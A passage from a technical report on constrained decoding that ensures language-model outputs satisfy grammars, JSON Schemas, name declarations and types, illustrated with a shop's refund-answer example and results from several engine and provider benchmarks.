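Only 16,505 of these answers are acceptable, about one in 15,750. The other 259,980,900 are refunds that violate Q, either because the customer doesn't own the order or because the amount is too high. If S pays whatever it reads, the obligation "for every y in L: wp(S, Q)" is false, so the validator is still needed. The mask rules out `refund(B02, 125000)`, the answer with one zero too many, because the grammar doesn't allow six digits. But it still allows `refund(B02, 99999)`, which would cost the shop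 87,499 cents more than the order was worth.

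## What JSON Schema enforcement covers in practice

Most programmers don't write a grammar by hand. They describe the output they want in JSON Schema, a language for stating which JSON values a program accepts, and an engine or a model provider derives the grammar from it. An exact mask guarantees that the output fits this grammar, but the output can still violate the schema if the translation left part of it out. Engines differ widely in how much of JSON Schema they translate.

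### A schema for the refund answer

JSON is a text format for data. An object, in curly brackets, pairs names (keys) with values, and an array, in square brackets, lists values. In JSON, the shop's three kinds of answer could look like this:

```
{"action": {"kind": "refund", "order": "A17", "amount": 4000}}
{"action": {"kind": "escalate", "reason": "damaged"}}
{"action": {"kind": "close"}}
```

A schema is itself written in JSON, and its instructions are known as keywords. This one describes the same answers as the four-rule grammar:

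```
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": { "action": { "anyOf": [
    { "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "kind":   { "enum": ["refund"] },
        "order":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z][0-9]{2}$" },
        "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 99999 } },
      "required": ["kind", "order", "amount"],
      "additionalProperties": false },
    { "type": "object",
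      "properties": {
        "kind":   { "enum": ["escalate"] },
        "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "missing", "disputed", "other"] } },
      "required": ["kind", "reason"],
      "additionalProperties": false },
    { "type": "object",
      "properties": { "kind": { "enum": ["close"] } },
      "required": ["kind"],
      "additionalProperties": false } ] } },
  "required": ["action"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
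```

`properties` gives a schema for the value of each key, `enum` lists the permitted values, `pattern` is a regular expression that a string must match, and `anyOf` requires the value to match at least one of several schemas.

The repeated `required` and `additionalProperties` lines are needed because JSON Schema is permissive without them. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) gives a schema for trees whose nodes have the keys `data` and `children`. The object `{"daat": 3, "hcilreden": true}` passes it, because neither key is mandatory and a validator ignores keys the schema doesn't list. Without `required`, a refund with no amount would pass the shop's schema.

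### From schema to grammar

*Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a conversion that follows the structure of the schema. An object becomes a chain of rules, one key after another. An array becomes a rule that refers to itself, so that it can repeat. `anyOf` becomes a choice between alternatives, and each reference to another part of the schema becomes a new grammar symbol. For the refund schema, the result is roughly

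```
answer    →  {"action": action }
action    →  refund  |  escalate  |  close
refund    →  {"kind": "refund", "order": " order ", "amount": amount }
escalate  →  {"kind": "escalate", "reason": " reason "}
close     →  {"kind": "close"}
```

where the rules for an order code, an amount and a reason are the same as before.

Types, enumerations and required keys are easy to enforce with a grammar. Limits on numbers take a little more work because a grammar matches digits, not quantities. A maximum of 99,999 means "at most five digits", but a maximum of 12,500 needs separate cases: any number of up to four digits, `10` or `11` followed by three digits, `12` followed by a digit from 0 to 4 and two more digits, and `12500`.

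JSON lets keys appear in any order. An object with ten required keys has 3,628,800 possible orders, so engines usually fix one. The resulting mask is incomplete because it blocks some texts that the schema allows, but this doesn't affect a program that looks up values by key. The schema also doesn't specify where white space may go. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out that two engines can therefore produce different outputs from the same schema, as models are sensitive to white space. This may change how good the answers are, but not whether they satisfy the schema.

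Some keywords fit a grammar badly or not at all:

- `oneOf` demands that a value pass *exactly* one of several schemas. The conversion above treats it like `anyOf`, which is harmless when the alternatives can't overlap. If one alternative allows amounts up to 5,000 and the other allows amounts from 4,000, then 4,500 passes both. The schema forbids it and the grammar lets it through.
- `allOf` demands that a value pass several schemas at once. For regular languages an engine can run the automata side by side, at the price of multiplying their numbers of states. For context-free languages the combination may not be context-free any more, and then no grammar of the usual kind describes it. `not` has the same problem.
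- `uniqueItems` forbids repeated items in an array. Suppose the shop lets the model refund several orders in one answer, each at most once. A finite automaton needs a separate state for every set of codes that may have appeared so far. With 2,600 codes there are 2^2600 such sets, a number with 783 digits. If the items are strings of any length, no context-free grammar can express the rule.
- `$ref` points to another part of the schema. If it points back to a part that contains it, the schema is recursive. A pushdown automaton handles this, but an engine built on finite automata has to refuse the schema or cap the depth.

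Uniqueness is hard to express as a grammar but easy to enforce with a short program, which can record the codes already used and either mask a repeat during decoding or reject it at the end.

### Why exact masks for the whole language are hard

Even an engine that doesn't use grammars at all has a harder problem to solve than a validator does. To compute the mask, it must determine whether *any* continuation of a partial text would satisfy the schema, whereas a validator only checks a finished value. This is a form of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a schema accepts at least one value.

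Suppose a shipping record has the true-or-false fields `express` and `insured`. One rule in an `allOf` requires every express parcel to be insured, and another forbids insuring any express parcel. Each rule alone allows `{"express": true`, but no completion satisfies both, so an exact mask must block `true` at that point. With hundreds of such rules over hundreds of fields, deciding whether a valid completion exists is the Boolean satisfiability problem. This problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time on some inputs. Validating a finished record is still easy because each rule only has to be checked once.

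Even validation is hard in the newest version of JSON Schema, 2020-12. Earlier work had shown that classical JSON Schema (all versions before 2019) allows validation in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Attouche and colleagues found that validation in 2020-12 is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and researchers widely believe that they need exponential time. The difficulty comes from the dynamic reference, a pointer whose target depends on the route by which the validator reached it. Ordinary pointers can always replace dynamic ones, but the schema can become exponentially larger. It can therefore be hard for a decoding engine to determine whether the text may end. Attouche and colleagues list satisfiability for the modern language as an open problem.

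These results describe how the worst case grows with the size of the schema. For any fixed schema, Attouche and colleagues prove that validation takes polynomial time in the size of the value, and they expect any practical effect of their hardness result to appear only in the future. The shop has one small schema without dynamic references, so none of this affects it. An engine that accepts schemas from anybody must either refuse the difficult ones or enforce them only in part.

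### Measuring what engines cover

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested the open engines Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and llama.cpp and the hosted services of OpenAI and Google on 9,558 real schemas from GitHub, Kubernetes configuration files, function-calling data and other sources. The paper distinguishes three kinds of coverage. A system has *declared* coverage of a schema if it processes the schema without an error. It has *empirical* coverage if its output in the experiment satisfied the schema. It has *true* coverage if its constraint allows exactly the values that the schema allows. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage.

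In this report's terms, true coverage means the mask is both sound and complete for the schema. A proof about the scaffold needs only soundness, but no experiment can establish even that, because a schema usually accepts and rejects infinitely many values. Geng and colleagues measured the other two kinds of coverage, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for the open engines. The model generated one answer per schema, always taking the most probable allowed token. The time limits were 40 seconds for compiling the schema and another 40 for generating the answer.

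The table gives declared coverage followed by empirical coverage, in percent, for four of the collections. In the GitHub collections, "easy" schemas have 10 to 30 fields, "medium" ones 30 to 100 and "hard" ones 100 to 500.

| System | Function calls | GitHub easy | GitHub medium | GitHub hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
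| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 | under 1 |

The hosted services rejected most of the GitHub schemas, but their output nearly always complied with the ones they accepted. The open engines accepted far more schemas, but their output complied less often. On the hard GitHub schemas, the compliance rate was 69 percent for Guidance, 41 percent for XGrammar and 6 percent for Outlines.

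Geng and colleagues trace Outlines' low compliance mainly to timeouts, which the scaffold can detect and send to its fallback H. Its 94 percent failure rate is therefore not the rate at which it let bad values through. The mask may also not be the reason an answer complies, since the unmasked model produced valid function calls 90 percent of the time. One compliant answer per schema is very weak evidence about the other answers that the mask would have allowed.

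### Schemas refused and schemas quietly weakened

The official JSON Schema test suite gives better evidence about the masks themselves. It is meant for people who build validators, and it covers the language in 45 categories, roughly one per keyword. Each test case has a schema and a set of values marked valid or invalid. Geng and colleagues tested whether each open engine could generate every valid value and blocked every invalid one. The next table counts the categories in which each engine failed at least once, by type of failure.

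| Engine | Failed to compile a schema | Blocked a valid value | Allowed an invalid value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

A failure to compile is inconvenient for the shop, but the error arrives before the model has written anything, and H can handle it. If the engine blocks a valid value, completeness fails but the proof still holds. Only the failures in the last column threaten the proof. If an engine accepts the shop's schema but ignores `maximum`, the scaffold receives no error or warning, and the limit is once again only an `assume` in any proof that relies on it.

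XGrammar compiled almost every schema but failed to block invalid values in 38 of the 45 categories. Geng and colleagues consider such permissiveness legitimate if it is disclosed, because the model often produces a valid value anyway. But a verifier can't rely on values that are only often valid. The low counts for the other engines in the last column make them look somewhat better than they are, because an engine can't enforce a schema incorrectly if it rejects that schema outright.

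The ranking calls for some caution because the benchmark's code is in the repository of the Guidance project, whose engine came out best. However, the schemas and the test suite are public, so anybody can repeat the test. The figures describe software from around the start of 2025, so a programmer who relies on a particular keyword should run the test suite's cases for that keyword on the engine version they use.

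### Masking against checking afterwards

*Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, argues that constrained-decoding engines may be the wrong tool because they miss so many schemas. It reports that some popular implementations covered as little as 50 percent of the same 9,558 schemas. Letting the model write freely, running a validator and feeding the errors back to the model covered 95 percent, and typically took 1 to 3 seconds longer per schema. The study attributes the engines' low coverage to the limits of context-free grammars, an explosion in the number of states, and tokens that straddle the grammar's boundaries. It adds that models have seen a lot of JSON in training, so the result might not carry over to other formats.

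For the shop, the 95 percent is about completed tasks rather than safety, because H takes over in the other 5 percent. An engine that covers 50 percent of schemas is just as safe if it refuses the rest, but less safe if it accepts them and enforces only part of each. Masking and validation also work well together, because a mask that enforces most of a schema leaves fewer errors for the validator to catch.

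In *ExtractBench* (February 2026), Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to extract data from 35 PDF documents into five schemas. When the schema was only in the prompt, 107 of 210 answers were valid. With the providers' constrained modes, the number fell to 77. The researchers suggest that tracking a large grammar may use up capacity the model needs for reading the document.

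Most of the decline appears to come from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected. It had produced 26 valid answers in the prompt-only test and now produced none. For the other four schemas together, the total fell from 81 to 77. Some results improved, such as those for research papers with long citation lists, where GPT-5.2 got 51 percent of fields right, up from 6 percent. But GPT-5 fell from 87 to 70 percent on credit agreements, so the suggestion about capacity may be partly right. The test is small, and newer models have since replaced all six it covered. The largest schema, with 369 fields, produced no valid answer in either mode.

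### What the providers promise

When OpenAI introduced its constrained mode in August 2024, it reported a score of 100 percent on its own evaluation of schema following. That score came from a model that is now old and from schemas that OpenAI chose. The current documentation is a better basis for a proof because it states what OpenAI guarantees and when the guarantee does not apply.

OpenAI's guide promises that the model's output will always follow the supplied schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises schema-compliant responses through constrained decoding, and Google's *Structured outputs* promises responses that adhere to the schema. All three promises cover only a subset of JSON Schema. Some of the details for Google come from its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, which announced added keywords, and Google's size limit comes from documentation that Ferguson and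 colleagues quote.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on numbers | yes | no | yes |
| Recursive schemas | yes | no | yes |
| `anyOf` | yes, except at the top level | yes, in up to 16 fields per request | yes |
| Order of keys | as in the schema | required keys first | as in the schema |
| Size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | 24 optional fields, 180 seconds to compile | may reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

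OpenAI also accepts a schema only if every object lists all its fields as required and forbids any others. Schemas taken from GitHub often break this rule for purely formal reasons, which may explain part of the low coverage in the 2025 benchmark. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's list of supported array keywords includes `uniqueItems`.

OpenAI and Anthropic both document an error for schemas outside the subset of JSON Schema they support, so the scaffold receives the error before it gets an answer. Schema Gateway's *Gemini structured output guide* warns that Gemini can ignore properties it doesn't support. This is weak evidence because Schema Gateway sells schema conversion, but a developer can test the claim in minutes by sending a schema with the keyword in question, asking for a value that violates it, and checking whether Gemini returns that value.

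A schema can also be weakened on the programmer's own machine before it is sent. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries delete `minimum` and `maximum` and write the limits into the field's description, where the model can read them but the mask doesn't enforce them. Helpers that validate responses then check them against the original schema, so the limit is still an enforced assumption. But if a programmer calls only the transformation, sends the result as an ordinary request and parses the reply with a standard JSON parser, no code checks the limit. Anthropic's Java library avoids this problem by rejecting schemas that contain `minimum` or `maximum`.

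### When the promise lapses

A model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal might not follow the schema. OpenAI's service puts the refusal text in a separate `refusal` field. Anthropic's sets the stop reason to `refusal` but still returns the status code for success, so a scaffold that checks only the status code would pass the refusal to its parser. Both providers also warn that the token limit may leave an answer incomplete. OpenAI's sample code for its older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema, also checks whether a content filter stopped the answer partway and whether the programmer supplied stop tokens.

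Anthropic documents one exception to schema enforcement, which is that the service doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of strings in an `enum`. A value can come back with a capital letter that the schema lacks, and the response still ends normally, with nothing to indicate the mismatch. This typically affects a word after a space, so it is unlikely in the refund schema, but the documentation doesn't rule it out. If `"kind"` came back as `"Refund"`, the shop's code S would recognise neither a refund nor an escalation and would end the conversation, so a customer with a valid claim would get nothing even though Q would hold.

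The same exception applies to strict tool calls, in which the model names a function for the scaffold to run and supplies its inputs. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the inputs follow the schema and that the tool's name is one of those available. The page doesn't mention capitalisation, so a programmer who reads only that page will expect a stronger guarantee than the service gives. Strict mode also doesn't force the model to call a tool. To guarantee a call, the programmer has to combine strict mode with a setting that requires one, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*.

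### The parts of a response that no schema covers

A response often contains more than the answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and *Define tools* notes that Claude often comments on what it is doing before it calls a tool. The grammar for a JSON answer applies only to the model's direct output, not to its thinking, tool calls or tool results, according to a note that appears in one version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* but not in another. Strict tool calls have their own grammar. The thinking is deliberately left unconstrained so that the model can reason freely before it has to fit the format.

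A scaffold that searches the whole response for something that looks like a refund will therefore read text that was generated without a mask. While weighing the case, the model might write `{"kind": "refund", "order": "B02", "amount": 99999}` as an example of what it should not do, so S must take its input only from the part of the response that the schema governs. If the shop displays the free text, a customer could also read "I have refunded your 125 dollars" when the model went on to escalate the case instead. Q does not forbid this because it only concerns payments.

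### The promise as a postcondition

Dafny and similar tools describe a call by what it requires beforehand and what it ensures afterwards. The providers' promise, with its exceptions, comes out like this:

```
requires  the service accepted the schema T that it received
ensures   if the response ended normally, without refusal, cut-off or filter,
          then its constrained part is a JSON text
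          whose value satisfies T
          (for Anthropic: apart from capital letters in enum strings)
```

T is the schema that reached the service, which may be weaker than the one in the programmer's source code. The `ensures` clause is still an environment assumption, because the scaffold can't inspect the provider's engine.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic advertise that programmers no longer need to retry badly formatted answers, and OpenAI adds that they need not validate them. Anyone who wants to prove Q should validate anyway. Running an ordinary JSON Schema validator with the original schema takes a tiny fraction of the model's running time, at least for a small fixed schema. With that check in place, the provider's promise only affects how often H runs.

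If OpenAI and Google enforce the refund schema as promised, it allows the same 259,997,405 answers as the handwritten grammar, not counting differences in white space. Anthropic's service would reject the schema because it sets limits on `amount`. Without those limits, any whole number is legal, so the model could again give the answer with one zero too many, 125,000 cents on B02, or a refund of −4,000 cents. Q as the shop wrote it would allow the negative refund, since −4,000 is less than the value of the order, and a payment service might treat it as a charge to the customer.

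Anthropic's flight search example works around the missing limits by listing the permitted numbers of passengers, 1 to 10, in an `enum`. Listing 99,999 amounts would be impractical, so the shop can instead declare the amount as a string with the pattern `^[1-9][0-9]{0,4}$`, which uses only features that Anthropic supports, and have S convert the string to a number. This brings the total back to 259,997,405.

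## Constraining names, types and meaning while the model writes

The handwritten grammar and the JSON schema both allow `refund(C99, 500)`, although the customer has no order C99. They define the format of an order code, but only the shop's database shows which orders exist. Similarly, a grammatical database query fails if it names a column that the table lacks, and a grammatical program doesn't compile if it uses an undeclared variable or puts a number where a string belongs.

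The scaffold can write facts into the grammar if it has them before the model starts. This is harder for names that the model declares as it writes.

### Why declaration before use is not context-free

Consider programs with one declaration and one use:

```
declare abb; use abb
```

A pushdown automaton would have to put the first name on its stack to compare it with the second. But a stack returns symbols in reverse order, so the automaton could check whether the second name is the first one backwards, but not whether the two are equal.

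No context-free grammar can generate exactly those programs in which every name has an earlier declaration. The proof uses the copy language, which contains every string w#w where w is a word made of the letters a and b. This is a standard textbook example of a language that no context-free grammar generates. Suppose a context-free grammar for the programs existed. The programs of the form `declare w; use v`, where w and v are words made of a and b, would then also form a context-free language, because this form is regular and the intersection of a context-free language with a regular one is always context-free. Each of these programs has only one declaration, so v must equal w. Erasing the fixed words and replacing the semicolon with # keeps the language context-free but produces the copy language, which is a contradiction.

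*Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and traces the idea to Robert Floyd, who showed in 1962 that no such grammar exists for the programming language ALGOL 60. The proof needs at least two different letters, because if every name were a string of a's, the stack could count them.

Compilers avoid the problem by parsing with a context-free grammar and separately looking up names in a symbol table, which lists what the program has declared. A mask has to do the lookup while the model is writing.

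### Building the grammar during generation

Zhang and colleagues call their solution decode-time grammars. Their program, GPROJ, keeps a record of the names that exist at the current point in the text. Each name has a sort, such as "buffer" or "column", and may have attributes, such as a buffer's shape. The record can start empty, or with a database's columns or a code repository's branches.

GPROJ generates a text as a template with gaps. One of the paper's examples is in TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors. The model has declared three buffers, which are areas of memory, named `A_shared`, `B_shared` and `C_local`. It now has to write a matrix multiplication, `T.gemm(…)`, whose first two arguments must be buffers in shared memory. For each gap, GPROJ does the following:

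1. It selects a grammar fragment for the sort of text that belongs in the gap. Where the fragment needs an existing name, it has a slot with a query attached, here "all buffers in shared memory".
2. It runs the query on the record and replaces the slot with the result, `("A_shared" | "B_shared")`.
3. It passes the fragment, now an ordinary context-free grammar, to the XGrammar engine, which computes the masks while the model fills the gap.
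4. If the new text declares a name, GPROJ adds it to the record before it moves to the next gap.

Without the brackets in the second step, the vertical bar would split the whole rule, and the grammar would accept the fragments `T.gemm(A_shared` and `B_shared)` instead of allowing a choice between two arguments. GPROJ also removes a block's local names from the record when the block ends, so later code can't refer to them.

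The query can be loose and return every declared buffer, or stricter and return only those with the right shape or a single name. A stricter query never allows a name that a looser one excludes, so GPROJ can change the strictness from gap to gap without a new proof.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single gap, every existing name the model refers to is in the record, provided that:

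- every place in the fragment where the text refers to an existing name is a slot;
- every slot's query returns at least one name;
- every slot's query returns only names from the record.

Every reference must be a name from the record, because a reference can only come from a slot, the slot's grammar contains only what the query returned, and the query returned only names from the record. As with every mask, this assumes that the engine enforces the grammar it receives.

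For a whole program, the theorem also assumes that each entry in the record matches a declaration visible at that point in the text. If the code that extracts declarations misreads one, the mask can permit a reference to a variable that doesn't exist. The guarantee also holds only between gaps, because GPROJ updates the record after it finishes a gap and so doesn't check whether a declaration comes before its use within the same gap.

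The theorem's premise about empty queries is easy to overlook. If a query returns nothing, GPROJ falls back to a looser fragment that accepts any identifier, so generation continues but without the guarantee for that gap. In one of the paper's examples, a template has a gap for a column name before any table exists, and the model may write any identifier there. Once the model has created a table with a column `c`, the next gap allows only `c`. A programmer who relies on the theorem must therefore turn this fallback off or prove that S is safe with an arbitrary name.

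### Why the grammars can't all be prepared in advance

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the simpler approach of compiling a collection of grammars beforehand and switching between them during generation. If there are infinitely many possible names, no finite collection of grammars, each with a fixed set of allowed names, can both exclude every undeclared name and always allow declared ones. This is true even if the rule for switching grammars may read the whole text so far.

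Suppose a program has declared only the name `x1` and must now use a name. The mask must allow `x1`, or it would block a legal program, and it must block every other name, because no other name has been declared. If the program had declared only `x2`, the mask would have to allow only `x2`, and so on for infinitely many names. A finite collection of grammars has only finitely many sets of allowed names, so it must use the same set for two of these programs, and that set is wrong for at least one of them.

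With n possible names, 2^n grammars would be enough, one for each set of declared names. For 20 names, that is over a million. The theorem covers only collections of grammars with fixed sets of names, so it is not a reason to prefer GPROJ to other methods that compute the allowed names from the text.

### Experiments with database queries and rare languages

Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The main test with SQL, the standard language for database queries, used 30 tasks from Spider, a public collection, with three runs per task. When the mask accepted any identifier as a column name, all 90 queries named a column that didn't exist. With no mask, 76 percent of the queries returned the same rows as the reference query. When the mask accepted only the right table's columns, 100 percent did.

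The 90 failures overstate the problem, because the mask with free names did far worse than no mask at all. They show how a small model performs when a template forces it to write a name in a fixed position, not how often it invents columns when it writes normally. A comparison on 60 samples gives a better idea of what the slot adds:

| Method | Correct result (percent) | Invalid columns | Tokens per query |
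|---|---|---|---|
| Mask with free column names | 0 | 60 | 20.8 |
| No mask | 70 | 11 | 22.9 |
| No mask, legal columns listed in the prompt | 93.3 | 4 | 17.2 |
| No mask, up to four tries after errors | 90 | 5 | 40.0 |
| Slot with the table's columns | 100 | 0 | 6.6 |

Listing the columns in the prompt provides most of the benefit, but not a guarantee. The perfect score in the last row is also partly due to the template, because the SQL fragment printed in the paper already contains the table's name, which leaves the model less to get wrong. On a separate set of simple queries, only 85 percent of results were correct when the slot allowed every column in the database, because the model could choose a real column from the wrong table.

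Larger models make the same kind of mistake in languages that are rare in their training data. In small tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 236 billion parameters, used constructs from a related language in all eight of the first TileLang programs it wrote without the mask. With the decode-time grammars, all 12 of its matrix multiplications compiled and gave correct results, as did seven of eight simpler programs. The eighth compiled but needed more memory than the processor had.

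Masking also has an advantage over retrying when the target system doesn't report errors. In CMake, a tool for building software, a misspelled variable silently becomes an empty string. Zhang and colleagues found that 8 of 11 classes of CMake error produced no message, so those errors would not trigger a retry.

GPROJ generated 10.6 to 17.8 percent fewer tokens per second than XGrammar alone in eight configurations with two models. On average, it generated 17.3 percent fewer tokens per second than decoding with no mask.

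### Can this expression still get the right type?

Checking a name is simple once the list exists, because the name is either on it or not. Types are harder because an expression with the wrong type may still become correct. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, give an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. A model has written

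```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. `parseInt` requires a string, so the program won't compile if the model closes the bracket now. But the model can still add `.toString()` to convert the number to a string. An ordinary type checker can't help because it only works on finished programs.

Mündler and colleagues build a prefix automaton, in which every reachable state leads to an accepting state, so the text so far is a viable prefix whenever the automaton has a state for it. Each state tracks the declared variables, their types and any type required at the current position. When a type is required, the automaton has to determine whether the unfinished expression can still be completed to have that type.

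It does this by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that turn an expression of one type into an expression of another. From `number`, the edge `.toString` leads to the type "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to `string`. This is the required type, so the mask allows the model to continue with `.toString`. The mask forbids `, 10)`, which the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama wrote here without type constraints.

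The graph is infinite because every function in TypeScript has a member `valueOf`, itself a function that returns the original one. The search could therefore continue indefinitely through functions that return functions. To prevent this, Mündler and colleagues stop the search from exploring types more complex than the starting type or the required one, unless those types contain a basic type that the search hasn't tried yet.

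The search is sound because it reports success only when it has found an actual sequence of operations, and any arguments those operations need can be literals such as `0` or `""`. Stopping early can only make the search miss a sequence that exists. The automaton therefore accepts only well-typed programs, but it may reject some well-typed programs with unusually complex types.

The automaton also requires functions to return a value on every path. DeepSeek Coder, another model, wrote a function to find the largest divisor of a number. Its loop returned the answer when it found one, but there was no return statement after the loop. The mask prevented the model from closing the function, so it added `return 1`. That happened to be a sensible answer, but a wrong one such as `return 7` would also have compiled.

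When Mündler and colleagues ran this check for every token in the vocabulary, every task exceeded the five-minute limit. Their program instead draws a token and checks only that one. If the token is illegal, the program sets its probability to zero and draws again. This produces the same distribution as a full mask. In a test with a small Gemma model, the first draw was legal 99.4 percent of the time. With a checker written in unoptimised Python, the type constraints increased the median time per task by 39 percent on one benchmark and 52 percent on the other.

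### How much type constraints helped

The tests used six models, all now old, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on TypeScript versions of two collections of short programming tasks. When the models wrote programs from a description without constraints, 540 of the programs failed to compile. Preventing every syntax error would have reduced this to 492, and the type constraints reduced it to 211.

The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5 percent of its previous value on average. Most programs had compiled without the constraints, and a program that compiles can still compute the wrong thing. When the task was to repair a program that didn't compile, the share rose by 37 percent.

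The proof covers only finished programs, so it is consistent with the 211 remaining failures, which Mündler and colleagues attribute to runs that reached the token or time limit before the program was complete. In one run, the mask prevented CodeLlama from calling `sort` on a number, which has no such function. The model wrote `.toString()` instead, then kept adding operations until it reached the limit. Unfinished runs like this must go to the fallback H.

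The experiment also differs from normal use. The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so always using it would prevent the model from writing some programs that compile without it. Mündler and colleagues therefore kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only those that failed. This estimates what a checker for the full language would achieve.

### Constraints that the programmer supplies

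The TypeScript checker took over 11,000 lines of Python, and enforcing a property other than types would require different code. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the general code from the code for a particular property. The programmer supplies a grammar with rules for turning text into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program fit together. The programmer also supplies one or more pruners, which are functions that remove unwanted trees from a set of trees.

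In their introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose it has written `1+2`. The second number is even so far, but it might continue, so `1+221` is still possible. If the model writes `+` next, the 2 becomes final and no continuation can be correct. ChopChop finds this out in four steps:

1. It lists the ways to read the unfinished text, here with the 2 as a complete number or as the first digit of a longer one.
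2. For each reading, it builds the set of all syntax trees that some continuation could produce.
3. It applies the pruners. One removes trees that contain even numbers, and another removes trees with an odd total.
4. It checks whether any tree is left. If none is, it forbids the token.

The set of trees is usually infinite, but a definition that refers to itself can describe it in finite space. For example, "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" covers every sum. ChopChop applies the pruners to such definitions. When it reaches a part that it has already processed, it links back to that part instead of processing it again, so the computation ends.

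ChopChop guarantees that every program it returns fits the grammar and satisfies the programmer's constraints. Nagy and colleagues used it to enforce types in a subset of TypeScript and to make a model write programs equivalent to a reference program. Two programs count as equivalent only if a fixed list of rewriting rules can turn one into the other, so some programs that compute the same result as the reference don't count. In both applications, the models produced acceptable programs more often with ChopChop than with a syntax mask or no mask, and Nagy and colleagues describe the extra computing time as small.

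### Valid plans and correct plans

*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) attaches logical rules to a context-free grammar. A rule can refer to parts of the syntax tree and to background facts. For example, in a grammar for a's followed by b's and then c's, a rule can require equal numbers of each letter, a condition that no context-free grammar can express. During generation, SEM-CTRL keeps every possible partial syntax tree for the text so far. A logic solver allows a token only if at least one of these trees can be extended without breaking a rule.

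One of their test problems was Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can't, for example, pick up a block while it is holding another. A plan is valid if every action in it is possible, and correct if it also reaches the goal, so a plan that only picks up a block and puts it back is valid but doesn't reach the goal.

To measure the two separately, Albinhassan and colleagues ran several versions of their system on 50 puzzles. The table gives the percentage of valid and correct plans for two Llama models.

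| Method | 1 billion parameters: valid / correct | 70 billion parameters: valid / correct |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0 / 0 | 40 / 30 |
| Syntax mask | 0 / 0 | 40 / 30 |
| Mask with logical rules | 100 / 6 | 100 / 40 |
| Mask with logical rules and tree search | 100 / 76 | 100 / 98 |

The logical rules made every plan valid, but the small model still solved only 3 of the 50 puzzles. The large improvement came from the tree search, which tries many valid plans and scores each by its distance from the goal. The search works only if a program can compute that score, as it can for a puzzle. The shop has no formula for whether a customer deserves a refund.

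The solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially. In practice, checking the rules took about 36 seconds per puzzle across the full set of 600, and about two minutes per task for long strings with matching counts.

### Where masks reach their limit

According to Zhang and colleagues, a record of names can ensure that a name exists, has the right sort and was declared in an earlier gap. It can also enforce attributes that never change after the declaration. In one test, the model chose a buffer with the wrong shape in 2.5 percent of the gaps when the slot checked only the sort. Checking the shape as well made this error impossible.

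Attributes that can change require tracking the program's state, because a record that only adds facts goes out of date when, for example, a later line makes an initialised buffer uninitialised again. Functional correctness and termination are further out of reach, because no algorithm can decide them for every program. Alan Turing proved this for termination in 1936, and H. G. Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

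For JSON Schema, an exact mask can be much harder to compute than a validator. For richer properties, it can be impossible. Nagy and colleagues point out that whether a partial text has an acceptable continuation is undecidable in general, even if a program can check every finished text. Suppose a model must write a program, then a complete log of one run of it, ending with the step at which it stops. A validator can check the finished answer by following the log line by line. But after the model has written the program, an acceptable log exists only if that program eventually stops. An exact mask would have to decide whether it does before the log begins, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

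A length limit makes the question decidable in principle, because only finitely many continuations remain. For the refund example, with its 20 tokens, there could still be 10^100 of them to try.

### Giving up some legal answers

A programmer can still get a guarantee by restricting the language. If a grammar allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, and no function can call itself, every program written in it stops. But the model then cannot write a program that waits for a server to respond unless the program sets a maximum number of attempts. The checker by Mündler and colleagues imposes a smaller restriction. It requires type annotations in several places where TypeScript makes them optional, because programs without them often failed to compile.

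The other way is to use a conservative mask, which, like the type search, allows a token only when it has found an acceptable continuation. Such a mask is sound even if the search performs badly, so a proof about S doesn't depend on the quality of the search. But the mask isn't guaranteed to be complete, and no error appears when it blocks a good answer, as with the faulty engine that never allowed `B`.

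A permissive mask instead allows every token except those proved to have no valid continuation. It never blocks a valid answer, but it can lead the model into a dead end. It is sound only if code also runs an exact check on the finished text before generation may stop. Such a check is possible for the program with its log, but not for the property "this program always stops".

### Listing the customer's orders

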